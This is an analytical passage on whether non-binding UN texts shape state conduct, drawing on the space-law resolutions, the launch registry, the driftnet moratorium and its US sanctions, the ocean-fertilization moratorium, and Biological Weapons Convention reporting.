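In 1965, two years before the Outer Space Treaty, Bin Cheng, a professor of air and space law at the University of London, asked whether the UN General Assembly had already made law. Customary law traditionally requires both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. There had been very little practice in space by 1963. Cheng argued that only the belief is essential and that practice merely helps to prove it. In his view, states that quickly came to share such a belief could create "instant" customary law, and a resolution could serve as evidence of the belief.

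*Some considerations regarding “‘Instant’ International Customary Law”, fifty years later* (Mejía-Lemos, 2015) explains that Cheng did not think a resolution binds by itself. Under his theory, states must accept the rule as law, and the text must give evidence that they do. Cheng thought a 1946 resolution calling genocide a crime under international law met these conditions. He excluded another from the same day, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, because he thought it lacked consensus.

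Cheng concluded that the space resolutions were not customary law. The 1961 text offers guidance, and the Declaration says that states "should be guided" by its principles. Cheng called the resolutions "non-binding standards". He thought that the ban on national claims might become customary law in time if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it.

Many lawyers reject even the conditional version. Mejía-Lemos concludes that established practice does not support custom based on belief alone, and Krivokapić, in *On the Issue of So-Called “Instant” Customs in International Law*, argues that instant custom contradicts the nature of custom. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* also require both practice and belief.

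Even if Cheng was right, sponsors would gain little from consensus alone. They would have to persuade every government to accept wording that treats the rule as existing law, and a reluctant government is likely to ask them to remove that wording.

### What the two space powers already wanted

The resolutions clearly supplied much of the treaty's language. It is harder to tell whether they changed what states did in space, because the rules suited the two states that could break them.

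The United States and the Soviet Union had already said they would not put nuclear weapons in orbit when the General Assembly asked them not to. They had little reason to want such weapons, since missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. But the Soviet Union did want a weapon that could travel part of the way around the Earth and approach the United States from the south, where American radar coverage was weak. It tested one from the mid-1960s and deployed it later in the decade. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the system did not violate the Outer Space Treaty because it would not complete an orbit. The ban may have influenced the weapon's design, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building it.

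The treaty affected other military uses even less. Cheng points out that it leaves the space between celestial bodies open to reconnaissance satellites, anti-satellite weapons and anything else that is neither nuclear nor capable of mass destruction. Both powers already relied on reconnaissance satellites. The strict rule applies to the Moon, where neither power had a base.

The ban on national claims had more substance. According to Cheng, the superpowers agreed to it quickly because neither knew which of them would land first. Each gave up its own possible claim in exchange for protection against the other's. Such a bargain is easiest to reach before the winner is known, which is a good argument for agreeing on rules early in a technology's life. It also meant that neither side gave up much at the time. The United States did land first, in 1969, and claimed no territory, but the treaty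 already bound it by then, so we cannot credit its restraint to the resolutions alone.

Very few governments had to change their behaviour, so although consensus in the Assembly was broad, the agreement that mattered was between the United States and the Soviet Union. When the Assembly adopted the Declaration, only those two had launched satellites on their own rockets. France joined them in 1965, and China and Japan followed in 1970. Other states had interests in space, and many pressed for the ban on claims, but they had no launch programmes to restrain. The treaty reflects this imbalance, since it could come into force with five ratifications, provided that they included those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom.

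The clause on private operators is the most likely to have had a real effect. It was a compromise, and it passed into the Outer Space Treaty almost word for word. Governments now license commercial satellites partly because Article VI of the treaty obliges them to authorise and supervise private activity. They would surely have regulated rockets for safety anyway, but they might not have accepted responsibility for everything a private company does in orbit.

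Two less famous parts of the 1961 resolution had very different effects. One noted "with satisfaction" that the International Telecommunication Union was planning a conference on radio frequencies for space, which would presumably have met without the resolution. The other asked the World Meteorological Organization to report by the following summer on how to use satellites for weather research and forecasting. That report led to the World Weather Watch, a system for sharing observations that the organisation set up in 1963 and still runs. President Kennedy had proposed cooperation on weather to the Assembly in September 1961, so American backing deserves part of the credit. Still, the resolution's contribution is easier to trace than that of a general principle, because it gave a named body a task and a deadline.

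### The launch registry after six decades

The registry of space objects is the clearest case of a habit that began with a resolution. The UN has kept it since 1962, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. States that have not joined the 1976 convention can still report under the 1961 resolution. In February 2026 the office was processing a Croatian submission in the document series for such reports.

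Governments took part willingly from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union even registered their first satellites, which they had launched before the resolution existed. Di Pippo, then the office's director, counted no more than 14 unregistered functional objects for any year between 1957 and 2010. The count covers satellites, probes and crewed craft but leaves out spent rocket stages and fragments. Registration was therefore nearly complete for launches in the voluntary period, and making it mandatory in 1976 cannot have raised the rate much.

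Gaps in registration grew only after 2010, when the duty to register had been in force for more than three decades. By the end of 2016, 27 percent of the objects launched in 2014 and 66 percent of those launched in 2015 were still unregistered. Some of these registrations were just late, since states often register a satellite long after launch. But Di Pippo also points to cheap small satellites, new operators that may not know about registration, and confusion over which state should register a satellite when several took part in the launch. By then, more than 70 states and international organisations had operated something in space, compared with a handful in the 1960s.

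The office's current figures differ slightly. UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) gives 19,928 registered objects out of about 21,750, or 92 percent. The office's website put the share at about 88 percent in July 2025 and about 85 percent in February 2026. A falling share is consistent with the pace of launches. Operators launched a record 4,434 satellites in 2025, according to Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026), while the UN registered 2,636, also a record. Some of those registrations were for earlier launches, so dividing the second number by the first does not give a registration rate. But if the two counts cover the same kinds of object, the backlog grew by about 1,800 in a year.

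An 85 percent share is still impressive for a practice that started as a request, but complying takes little effort. A government only has to submit a few details about an object that other states can often track themselves. Di Pippo describes the American military's tracking network as the most widely used source of orbital data. The registry's particular value is legal, because it identifies the state that has jurisdiction over an object. But states still choose how much to report. Russia, for example, does not register its spent rocket stages.

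### The texts that stayed voluntary

Tracing successes such as the Outer Space Treaty back to earlier texts such as the Declaration is a poor way to estimate how often voluntary texts become law. Suppose that governments concluded ten treaties on new technologies over some period, and that voluntary texts preceded eight of them. Even then, if governments adopted 200 such texts in the same period, only 4 percent became treaties. And if 4 percent of comparable subjects without a voluntary text also ended up with a treaty, the texts may have made no difference.

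The United Nations collection of space law contains five sets of principles that the General Assembly adopted between 1963 and 1996. The first is the 1963 Declaration, and the other four deal with television broadcasting by satellite, remote sensing (observing the Earth from space), nuclear power sources, and cooperation for the benefit of developing countries. The Assembly voted on the broadcasting principles and adopted the rest by consensus. Only the Declaration has become a general treaty, which is one in five of all the sets, or one in four of those adopted by consensus. The sample is far too small to support a general rate, but it makes the Declaration look more like an exception than a typical case.

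Counting only treaties understates the effect of voluntary texts, because their terms can also become binding through national law. Under the UN's 1986 remote-sensing principles, a country should have access to images of its own territory on reasonable terms. A 1992 American law requires licensed satellite companies to offer their unprocessed data to the government of any country they photograph. The similarity suggests that Congress may have taken the idea from the UN, but does not prove it.

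A treaty does not guarantee success either. The Moon Agreement of 1979 also develops ideas from the Declaration and is legally binding, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Voluntary texts can even work against binding ones. In *Hard v. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft and hard law are often antagonists, and criticise earlier scholars for treating them almost entirely as alternatives or complements. A government that dislikes a treaty rule can promote a softer text elsewhere that conflicts with the rule.

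To answer the objection, researchers would have to list every relevant text when it was adopted, before anyone knew which would succeed. They would need to decide in advance what counts as becoming law or habit, and follow each text for the same number of years. They would also need a comparison group, such as subjects on which governments proposed a text but failed to agree. Drafting records could then show whether later negotiators worked from the earlier text or arrived at similar wording independently.

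The last part of this evidence is good for the Outer Space Treaty, since its preamble cites the resolutions and whole clauses match. The comparison is missing, because there was no other space race, without a Declaration, to compare it with. The timing also suggests that something besides habit was needed. The Declaration became a treaty in just over three years, once the US government feared losing the race to the Moon, whereas the remote-sensing principles are still voluntary after 40 years.

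## The view that a text works when someone with leverage enforces it

The Declaration of 1963 became a treaty quickly because both space powers wanted one. Some scholars think voluntary texts generally succeed this way. In their view, a text changes conduct when someone with leverage over the states or companies it covers is willing to use that leverage, which is usually control over something valuable, such as an export market, a port or a satellite licence. They think neither the adoption rule nor the passage of time explains much.

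### Agreement among the large markets

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued for a version of this view in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) and summarised it in an essay for Cato Unbound the same year. Drezner measures a government's power partly by the size of the market it regulates. A company that wants to sell in a very large market has to meet that market's rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make different products for different countries. At the time, Drezner thought only the United States and the European Union had markets big enough to let them set rules for everyone else.

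Drezner's central claim is that agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global governance. If they agree and smaller states object, the powers can write the rules in a club such as the OECD and press the others to follow. If they disagree and each has allies, rival standards emerge, as happened with genetically modified crops.

When the powers disagree and neither side can win many others over, Drezner expects "sham standards". Kal Raustiala, a co-author of the 1998 book on environmental commitments, describes these in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) as rules too loose and ambiguous to have real effect. Governments still adopt them to satisfy people at home who want something done. Drezner expected them in the regulation of online content, since governments disagree widely about what to forbid.

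According to Underdal's law, any reluctant state can weaken a text, whereas Drezner thinks only the reluctance of great powers matters much, because they can pressure everybody else. Drezner's theory is easy to apply circularly, by treating every success as proof that the great powers agreed and every failure as proof that they didn't. A fair test has to establish what each power wanted before the outcome was known.

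Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three choices governments make when they write an agreement: whether it is legally binding, how much change it demands, and whether it provides for monitoring and penalties. These choices need not go together. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty to reduce their nuclear arsenals, but the White House described it as codifying cuts both presidents had already announced. The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital was not binding, yet regulators in many countries wrote it into their rules.

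Raustiala also points out that powerful states tend to shape commitments to their liking, so the same agreement may demand more of weaker states. If enforcement is a separate choice, a government can add it later to a text that contains none, as the United States did with a resolution on fishing nets.

### The campaign against large driftnets

A driftnet hangs upright in the water, held by floats and weights, and entangles whatever swims into it. By the late 1980s some driftnets were at least 48 kilometres long. Crews set them for fish and squid but also caught dolphins and seabirds, and nets that broke loose could keep killing animals. More than 1,000 vessels used large driftnets on the high seas, according to the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989).

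Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had the largest fleets. Japan alone licensed more than 400 boats to catch squid with driftnets in the North Pacific. Taiwan had no seat in the Assembly, and South Korea joined the UN only in September 1991, so of the three, only Japan could have broken the consensus on the first resolution.

That resolution, adopted on 22 December 1989, recommended moratoria on all large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992. It asked fleets to leave the South Pacific a year earlier and to stop expanding elsewhere immediately. It also made a large exception for any region where the governments concerned analysed the data together and took measures that prevented "unacceptable impact".

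In October 1991 the Assembly's Second Committee received two rival drafts, one from a group that included the United States and the other from Japan alone. The committee's report, *Development and International Economic Cooperation* (UN General Assembly, 1991), contains both. The last column below comes from *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (UN General Assembly, 1991).

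| | US-backed draft | Japan's draft | Text adopted in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the fishing | 30 June 1992 | No date | 31 December 1992, with fishing effort halved by 30 June |
| Scientific evidence | Reviews found major harm | More study needed | Some states' reviews could not rule out harm |
| Action by individual states | Encouraged | Not mentioned | Encouraged |

In late November Japan announced that it would end its driftnet fishing by the end of 1992. On 6 December the committee approved the compromise without a vote, and Japan withdrew its own draft. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 December, also without a vote.

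Japan had gained six months and softer wording, as Underdal would have predicted. But the second text left out the 1989 exception, which made it stricter than the first, even though Japan could still have broken the consensus. The obvious explanation is pressure from outside the negotiations. President George H. W. Bush's administration "lobbied hard" for the moratorium, according to Salem Press' *Great Events from History*, after campaigns by Greenpeace and other groups.

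### How American law threatened the fleets

In November 1992, two months before the deadline, the United States enacted the *High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act* to back the moratorium with trade sanctions. The act required the government to list every nation whose vessels or citizens still used large driftnets on the high seas, and to bar those nations' driftnet vessels from American ports.

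An import ban on fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment came next. The Commerce Department had until 10 January 1993 to identify the first offending nations. The President was to order the ban against them when he received the department's notice, and the Treasury had 45 days to carry it out. Nations identified later would first get 90 days of consultations.

If a nation continued fishing or retaliated against the ban, the Commerce Department had to report this to the President within six months. The President could then ban imports of any of that nation's products for any length of time. Earlier law had allowed such bans only on fish and wildlife products, so the 1992 act greatly increased what a country could lose. A government that protected its squid boats might now endanger its exports of cars or televisions, though the President did not have to impose such a ban and international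 trade rules still applied.

All three Asian governments ended their authorised high-seas driftnet fisheries by the deadline. In December 1994 the Second Committee adopted by consensus another resolution that noted "substantial progress" since 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*.

Some illegal fishing continued. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2013) lists what patrols from the North Pacific countries saw after 2001:

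| Period | Sightings of driftnet vessels | Vessels apprehended |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | 52 | 7 |
| 2005–2007 | 169 | 7 |
| 2008–2010 | 29 | 4 |
| 2011–2013 | 3 | 2 |

The same vessel may appear more than once among the sightings. Sightings peaked at 98 in 2006, but the agency was unsure whether illegal fishing had grown or patrols had only found boats that were already there. These numbers are small compared with a fleet of more than 1,000, and in 2013 the patrols saw no driftnet vessels at all. Trade threats would not have worked well against the remaining boats, because some had no government to threaten. For example, two vessels seen in 2012 claimed to be Indonesian, but Indonesia denied it.

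### What the threat did and what the resolutions added

Japan decided to stop almost a year before the 1992 act became law, so the act cannot explain that decision. But Congress had been considering the bill since 1991, and a 1987 law already let the President restrict fish imports from countries that would not agree to have their driftnet fleets monitored. The three governments had good reason to take such threats seriously, because their exports to the United States were worth far more than the squid. Their boats could also catch squid with baited or lighted lines, as a legal fleet in the North Pacific still does. American pressure would probably have ended much of this fishing without any UN text.

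Another dispute from the same years gives some idea of how that might have gone. The United States banned tuna imports from Mexico because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins, and no UN resolution supported the ban. Mexico complained under GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, and a panel ruled in its favour in September 1991. Mexico and other countries still accepted limits on dolphin deaths in 1992, so pressure may have worked there too, although the United States had lost the case. The comparison is imperfect because the United States never imposed its driftnet sanctions on Japan, so Japan had no ban to challenge.

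The resolutions' own contribution is clearest in how American demands changed. Congress wanted monitoring in 1987, but in 1990, after the first resolution, it made carrying out the UN moratorium official US policy. The dates in American law also followed the UN's. A separate law on marine mammals required exporters to prove that their fish had not been caught with large driftnets after 1 July 1992, the day after the first UN deadline. When the Assembly moved the deadline to 31 December, Congress moved the American date to 1 January 1993.

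The second resolution also gave the United States an answer to the charge that it was bullying its trading partners. Paragraph 4 encourages governments to act against driftnet fishing "individually and collectively", and Congress quoted this among its reasons for the 1992 act. The United States had sponsored the October draft, which already contained the phrase, so it had helped to write the permission it later cited. Congress also described the resolution as "approved unanimously", which sounds stronger than adoption without a vote. The same act urged the President to seek changes to GATT that would take environmental laws into account, so lawmakers apparently doubted that the resolution had settled the trade question.

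Consensus probably made it easier for other countries to help with enforcement. China agreed with the United States on joint measures to carry out the 1991 resolution, including a programme that puts Chinese officers on American patrol ships. Japan, once the main obstacle, made 67 of the 98 sightings in 2006. Either government would have found it harder to join a purely American campaign.

Pacific island states also had leverage, because they controlled access to tuna grounds that Asian fleets wanted. They adopted a convention against driftnets in November 1989, a month before the first UN resolution, and the fleets left the South Pacific before the UN's deadline of July 1991. The island states may deserve more credit for this than either the Assembly or the United States.

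On this evidence, the threat was probably the main reason the Asian fleets stopped, but the resolutions also helped turn an American demand for monitoring into a demand for a complete ban by a fixed date, which other countries could support. Japanese cabinet papers from the autumn of 1991 would be the best way to check this.

### A moratorium nobody enforced

In 2008 governments also agreed by consensus to restrict fertilizing the ocean with iron, but none of them took on enforcing the restriction. Where iron is scarce, adding it can make plankton bloom. The plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits, but it ran out of money.

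Meeting in Bonn in May 2008, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilization took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system to control it. They made an exception for small scientific studies in coastal waters. The convention is a binding treaty, but this decision was worded as a request and included no inspections or penalties. The United States has never joined the convention.

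A test came eight months later, in January 2009, when the German research ship *Polarstern* sailed for the Southern Ocean with German and Indian scientists and about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate for an experiment called LOHAFEX. The German environment minister, who had presided over the Bonn conference, wanted it stopped. The research ministry suspended the experiment, commissioned reviews of its environmental risks and legality, and then let it go ahead. The scientists fertilized about 300 square kilometres of open ocean. Small crustaceans ate much of the algal bloom that followed, and little carbon sank.

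LOHAFEX was far from any coast, so it is hard to fit within the exception, though its defenders argued that it was small, harmless and scientifically useful. The decision gave Germany's environment ministry grounds to object and forced a delay, but a ministry with different priorities had the final say.

The next case was much harder to justify as research. In July 2012 a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett, in British Columbia, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific west of the Haida Gwaii islands. Russ George, the former head of Planktos, led the project. The villagers hoped to revive their salmon runs and earn money from carbon credits.

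Canada was a party to the biodiversity convention and had jurisdiction over the company. Its officials knew about the plan and had warned the company, but did not stop the ship from sailing. The environment ministry opened an investigation and searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution followed. Other governments criticised the dumping, though none threatened Canada's trade.

The parties to the international treaties on dumping at sea expressed "grave concern" and in 2013 adopted an amendment that would make a ban on ocean fertilization legally binding, except for approved research. The amendment could take effect only once two thirds of the parties accepted it, and more than a decade later too few had done so.

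This fits the view that texts need enforcement, but the decision may still have discouraged researchers. Scientists had run about a dozen iron experiments in the open ocean since 1993, and after LOHAFEX they ran none of comparable size for more than ten years. The decision may have worried funders, or the disappointing results may have put them off. Iron dumping also differs from driftnet fishing in ways unrelated to enforcement. A driftnet fleet returns to the same waters every season and sells its catch abroad, whereas a single ship can spread its iron and leave within weeks.

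### When the enforcer is selective or loses interest

Relying on one powerful government means accepting its choice of targets. The 1992 act defined a large driftnet as one of 2.5 kilometres or more, but until January 1994 it exempted European boats that used nets of up to five kilometres in the north-east Atlantic under European rules. It gave Asian fleets no such exemption. Drezner's theory can explain this, since the United States needed Europe's agreement more than Taiwan's.

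The United States was also slow to act against Italy, whose boats continued to use large driftnets in the Mediterranean by the hundreds. American conservation groups went to court, and in 1996 a judge ordered the government to identify Italy under the act. The government then negotiated an agreement with Italy and imposed no import ban. The fishing continued, and the United States identified Italy again in 1999. The European Union banned driftnets for tuna, swordfish and similar species from 2002.

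The moratorium put little burden on the United States, which enforced it, because the country already prohibited its own citizens and vessels from using large driftnets when it passed the 1992 act. Most of the burden fell on other countries, as Raustiala would expect. The case is therefore a poor guide to dangers that the enforcing government creates itself. Promises made under threat may also last only as long as the threat, which is one worry about China's 2015 pledge to the United States on commercial hacking.

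Ann Florini, a governance scholar then working in Singapore, raised another objection to Drezner in Cato Unbound (2007). She argued that governments were no longer the only regulators, and expected global regulation to need China and India as decision-makers. That prediction has held up well. American fisheries law now covers many kinds of illegal fishing, and NOAA Fisheries' *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch* (2026) shows that pressure on China has had mixed results. China took corrective action over illegal fishing that the agency identified in 2021, but not over a further case in 2023, and the agency identified it again in 2026. Of the seven nations and entities identified for illegal fishing in 2023, four, including Taiwan, took corrective action. China, Mexico and Grenada did not, and may now face restrictions on port access and fish imports.

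American interest in driftnets has faded but not disappeared. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Annual Driftnet Reports to Congress*, the government stopped publishing a separate yearly report on them after a 2023 law moved the subject into a broader report. The patrol that began in the early 1990s to enforce the moratorium still runs, but now covers all illegal fishing. Seapower's *U.S. Coast Guard, Canadian Forces, International Partners Conclude Operation North Pacific Guard* (2026) reports that the American ship patrolled for 25 days in 2026 and inspected eight vessels. In 2013 a single cutter patrolled for 81 days. Since the illegal driftnet fleet had almost vanished by then, the shorter patrol may be a sign of success.

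Enforcement written into national law can outlast one president's interest in it. The import ban remains in the U.S. Code, and a 1995 law bars American officials from entering any fisheries agreement that would prevent full implementation of the 1991 resolution. In the Italian case, the 1992 act also gave private groups a way to force a reluctant government to act. The United States now opposes most resolutions that the Assembly puts to a vote, but it would need an act of Congress to drop its commitment to this one.

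## Whether governments report honestly when nobody checks

Patrol ships could see whether a boat was using a driftnet, but nobody can observe the world's laboratories that way, so the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention ask one another for yearly written reports on them. The parties created this reporting system by consensus in 1986, extended it in 1991 and last revised it in 2011. In almost four decades, nobody has had the job of checking the reports.

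### What the forms ask and who reads the answers

Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. An official called the national contact point collects the information from ministries and laboratories and fills in six forms.

| Form | What it asks about | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest containment | 1987 |
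| A, part 2 | National biodefence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1987 |
| C | Publication of research results | 1987 |
| E | Laws, regulations and other national measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | 1991 |

In 2011 the parties deleted form D, which covered contacts between scientists. On a cover page, a government can tick "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare" for any form.

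The returns go to the convention's Implementation Support Unit, a UN office in Geneva with a staff of four. The unit posts them on a website, where every party can use a password to read them all. The public can read a return only if the government that wrote it agrees. In August 2025 the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates that 35 percent of that year's returns were public, according to the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public could read 31 of 104 returns in 2023.

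Nobody verifies the returns. The unit reports which governments have filed, but it has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse what they write. A party that doubts another's return can raise the matter privately, though few seem to. Feakes reminded the delegates that the returns are not a substitute for verification and were never meant to be used to assess compliance.

Few of the officials who write returns read other countries' returns either. The unit polled contact points at a workshop in Geneva at the end of 2024, and about 60 people answered. Of these, 29 percent never looked at another country's return, 30 percent hardly ever did, 34 percent sometimes did, and 7 percent, or roughly four people, did so regularly. People who came to a workshop on the subject were probably more interested in it than the average contact point, so the share of regular readers among all contact points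 may be lower. A third of those who answered spent more than two weeks preparing their own country's return.

Language is part of the problem, since most governments file in only one of the UN's six official languages. One person Shearer and colleagues interviewed recalled an estimate that translating everything by hand would cost about a million dollars a year, nearly half of the convention's budget. The website has offered machine translation since 2024, which should make the reports easier to read.

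Even a modest change to this arrangement has been contentious. In August 2025, the convention's working group discussed a draft that would have had the unit compile factual information about the returns. Switzerland supported this because the unit's reports contain only statistics. Iran wanted the text to rule out open sources, which outsiders would normally use to check a government's account.

### How many governments take part

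Participation has grown a great deal, though from a low base. The 1987 and 2010 figures come from Ralf Trapp, a disarmament consultant writing for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2011). The next two come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), and the latest is from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025).

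| Year | Returns filed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 30 |
| 2010 | 71 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 |

The 2024 figure was a record, equal to about 60 percent of the parties at the time. Governments had filed 101 returns by mid-August 2025 and 108 by mid-September, so that year could set a new record. The convention then had 189 parties, of which 35 had never filed a return, down from 62 in 2020.

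More than half of the parties took part in a single year for the first time in 2021, 34 years after the first exchange. The request hardly changed over that period, so it cannot explain the recent rise, but the help available to governments did change. Between 2022 and August 2025 the unit ran 55 training events for officials from 145 parties, funded mostly by voluntary donations, and Feakes attributes much of the rise to this outreach. Feakes also notes greater interest among governments, to which the Covid pandemic may have contributed, and warns that the gains could be reversed if the donations stop.

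Assistance matters because the first return is the hardest to write. Officials have to find out which laboratories count and whom to ask, while in later years they can update the previous return. Shearer and colleagues found that of the 128 states that had first filed by 2020, 88 took part in at least half of the following years. At the August 2025 meeting, Bhutan's delegation attributed missing returns more to a lack of resources than to a lack of political will, and other delegations agreed, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

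The parties have never agreed on whether they must file. The 1986 text says that they "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation". Some governments read this as a political commitment that they have to keep, while others read it as voluntary. Delegates repeated both positions in August 2025, and several supported making the returns mandatory. That would settle the argument about filing but would not make the returns more accurate.

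### False and incomplete returns

The best-known false returns came from the Soviet Union. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people in military institutes and in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and still did so at the 1986 conference that created the returns.

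The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first year. It named some of the institutes that worked on weapons but presented their work as defensive or civilian. This required few outright lies, because the forms then had no question about whether a country had a weapons programme. A government could correctly list a high-containment laboratory without stating its purpose.

Other governments learned the truth about the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where the hosts evaded many of their questions.

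In early 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history, had continued in breach of the convention. He banned it by decree in April, and in May told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That year Russia filed the new form F, on past programmes, in which it acknowledged offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. In August 2025 Russia's delegate told the working group that the country had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987. If both statements are true, Moscow filed returns for five years, from 1987 to 1991, while it was running the programme.

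Form F, which the parties had agreed on only in September 1991, helped a little by giving Russia's new government a place to put the admission on record. But the admission came mainly because of the defector, the foreign pressure and the change of regime, and Yeltsin had already made it in public. The return also left a lot out. The United States has complained for years that Russia's returns do not show whether the old programme was fully dismantled, and since 2021 it has said that Russia now has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Foreign experts have never been able to inspect Russia's main military biological institutes.

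Governments that regard themselves as law-abiding also omit activities from their returns. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had made only harmless bacteria in it. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The US government considered the projects defensive and legal, but had not declared them in its returns. Another country that discovered the undeclared factory might well have suspected an offensive weapons programme.

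Most defects are omissions. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, about half of the returns filed in 1991 were incomplete, as were 15 to 25 percent in other years. These figures cover missing or blank forms, which anyone can see. Nobody can produce a similar figure for returns that are complete but false.

A return that declares no weapons programme is reassuring only to the extent that a government with a secret one would have trouble filing it. Suppose that 100 governments file returns and all report that they have no secret weapons programme, but five of them do. A return picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being false, the same chance a reader would have given before reading any of them. If inspectors can expose three of the five, two of the remaining 97 clean returns are false, or about 2 percent.

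The example somewhat understates the value of the returns, because much of the suspicion they address concerns governments that have nothing to hide. If a satellite photographs a large new laboratory with elaborate ventilation, a return that explains the laboratory's purpose and names its research programme lets other governments compare the explanation with scientific papers and with what visitors have seen. Returns with more checkable detail are harder to fake. The forms have become less useful by this standard, because journals and outbreak-reporting websites now supply much of the information in forms B and C faster, and many laboratories that do risky work at lower levels of containment may not appear in form A at all.

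### What officials say they get from the returns

Few people read the returns, and the worst offender lied in them. To find out why governments still submit them, Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Of these people, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts.

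The interviewers followed a guide but let people talk about what mattered to them, and promised not to attribute remarks to anyone. Four researchers then tagged the transcripts and notes with 73 codes for things such as a particular form or complaint. They prioritized themes that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegations and independent experts raised at very different rates, and added others they thought important.

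Many of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed doubted the accuracy of at least some returns. Several thought that governments share only what they want to share, and are unlikely to include anything incriminating or anything others could not already find out. Some errors are innocent, since countries differ over what counts as biodefence. But because there is no process for questioning a return, readers usually cannot tell an honest mistake from a deception. Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance.

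The best argument for keeping the returns came from the same interviews. Officials from many delegations said that compiling a return teaches them which laboratories in their country handle dangerous organisms and who is responsible for them, and sometimes reveals that no law covers a particular activity. Officials in poorer countries also use the process to identify where they need foreign help. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events similarly argues that a return obliges a government to check that it knows about all the relevant work on its territory, and brings together ministries that would not otherwise discuss the subject.

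This benefit is plausible. If a health ministry finds an unguarded collection of anthrax cultures in a university freezer, the world is slightly safer, even if no other government reads the form. This would also be a clear effect in the sense used here, because the ministry would not have searched without the request.

The evidence for it is thin, though. It consists of what officials say about a task that is part of their job. The team invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, so those who agreed to talk were probably more committed to the convention than those who did not. The interviewees also included the chief and deputy chief of the unit that runs the system. The study does not assess whether its interviewees were right, and it does not compare any country's laboratories before and after a first return.

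The benefit may often be small. Many contact points have no legal power to make another ministry or a private laboratory answer them, as Feakes told the working group. In the 2024 poll, 42 percent of respondents had been involved for only one or two years, so what a government learns may be lost when an official leaves. The government would also have learned some of it anyway, because UN Security Council resolution 1540, on keeping weapons out of the hands of terrorists, and the World Health Organization's reviews of emergency preparedness cover many of the same questions.

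The recent growth in participation offers a way to find out. Nine countries filed for the first time in 2025 alone. Starting from a few years before the first return, researchers could compare the laws and laboratory inventories of such countries with those of similar countries that have still not filed. The comparison would be imperfect, because countries that ask for the training may already be planning reforms, but it would be much better evidence than interviews.

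Even good results would apply only to governments that want to control their laboratories but lack the information to do so, which was not the case for the Soviet government, since it knew exactly what its laboratories were doing.

### The Secretary-General's power to investigate

The UN has another voluntary arrangement for the same weapons, which does not depend on the honesty of the accused. Any member state can report a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons to the Secretary-General, who can send experts, without a vote, to establish whether it happened. The convention's own procedure instead sends complaints to the Security Council. When Russia used that procedure in November 2022, with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, only China voted with it.

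The Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged use of these weapons grew out of a dispute between the superpowers. In 1981 the United States accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. A group of UN experts investigated but reached no firm conclusion. In December 1982 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate future reports and to draw up procedures for doing so. The Assembly adopted the resolution by a recorded vote, with the Soviet Union and its allies voting against. They argued that a majority in the Assembly had no right to add an enforcement procedure to the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical as well as biological weapons.

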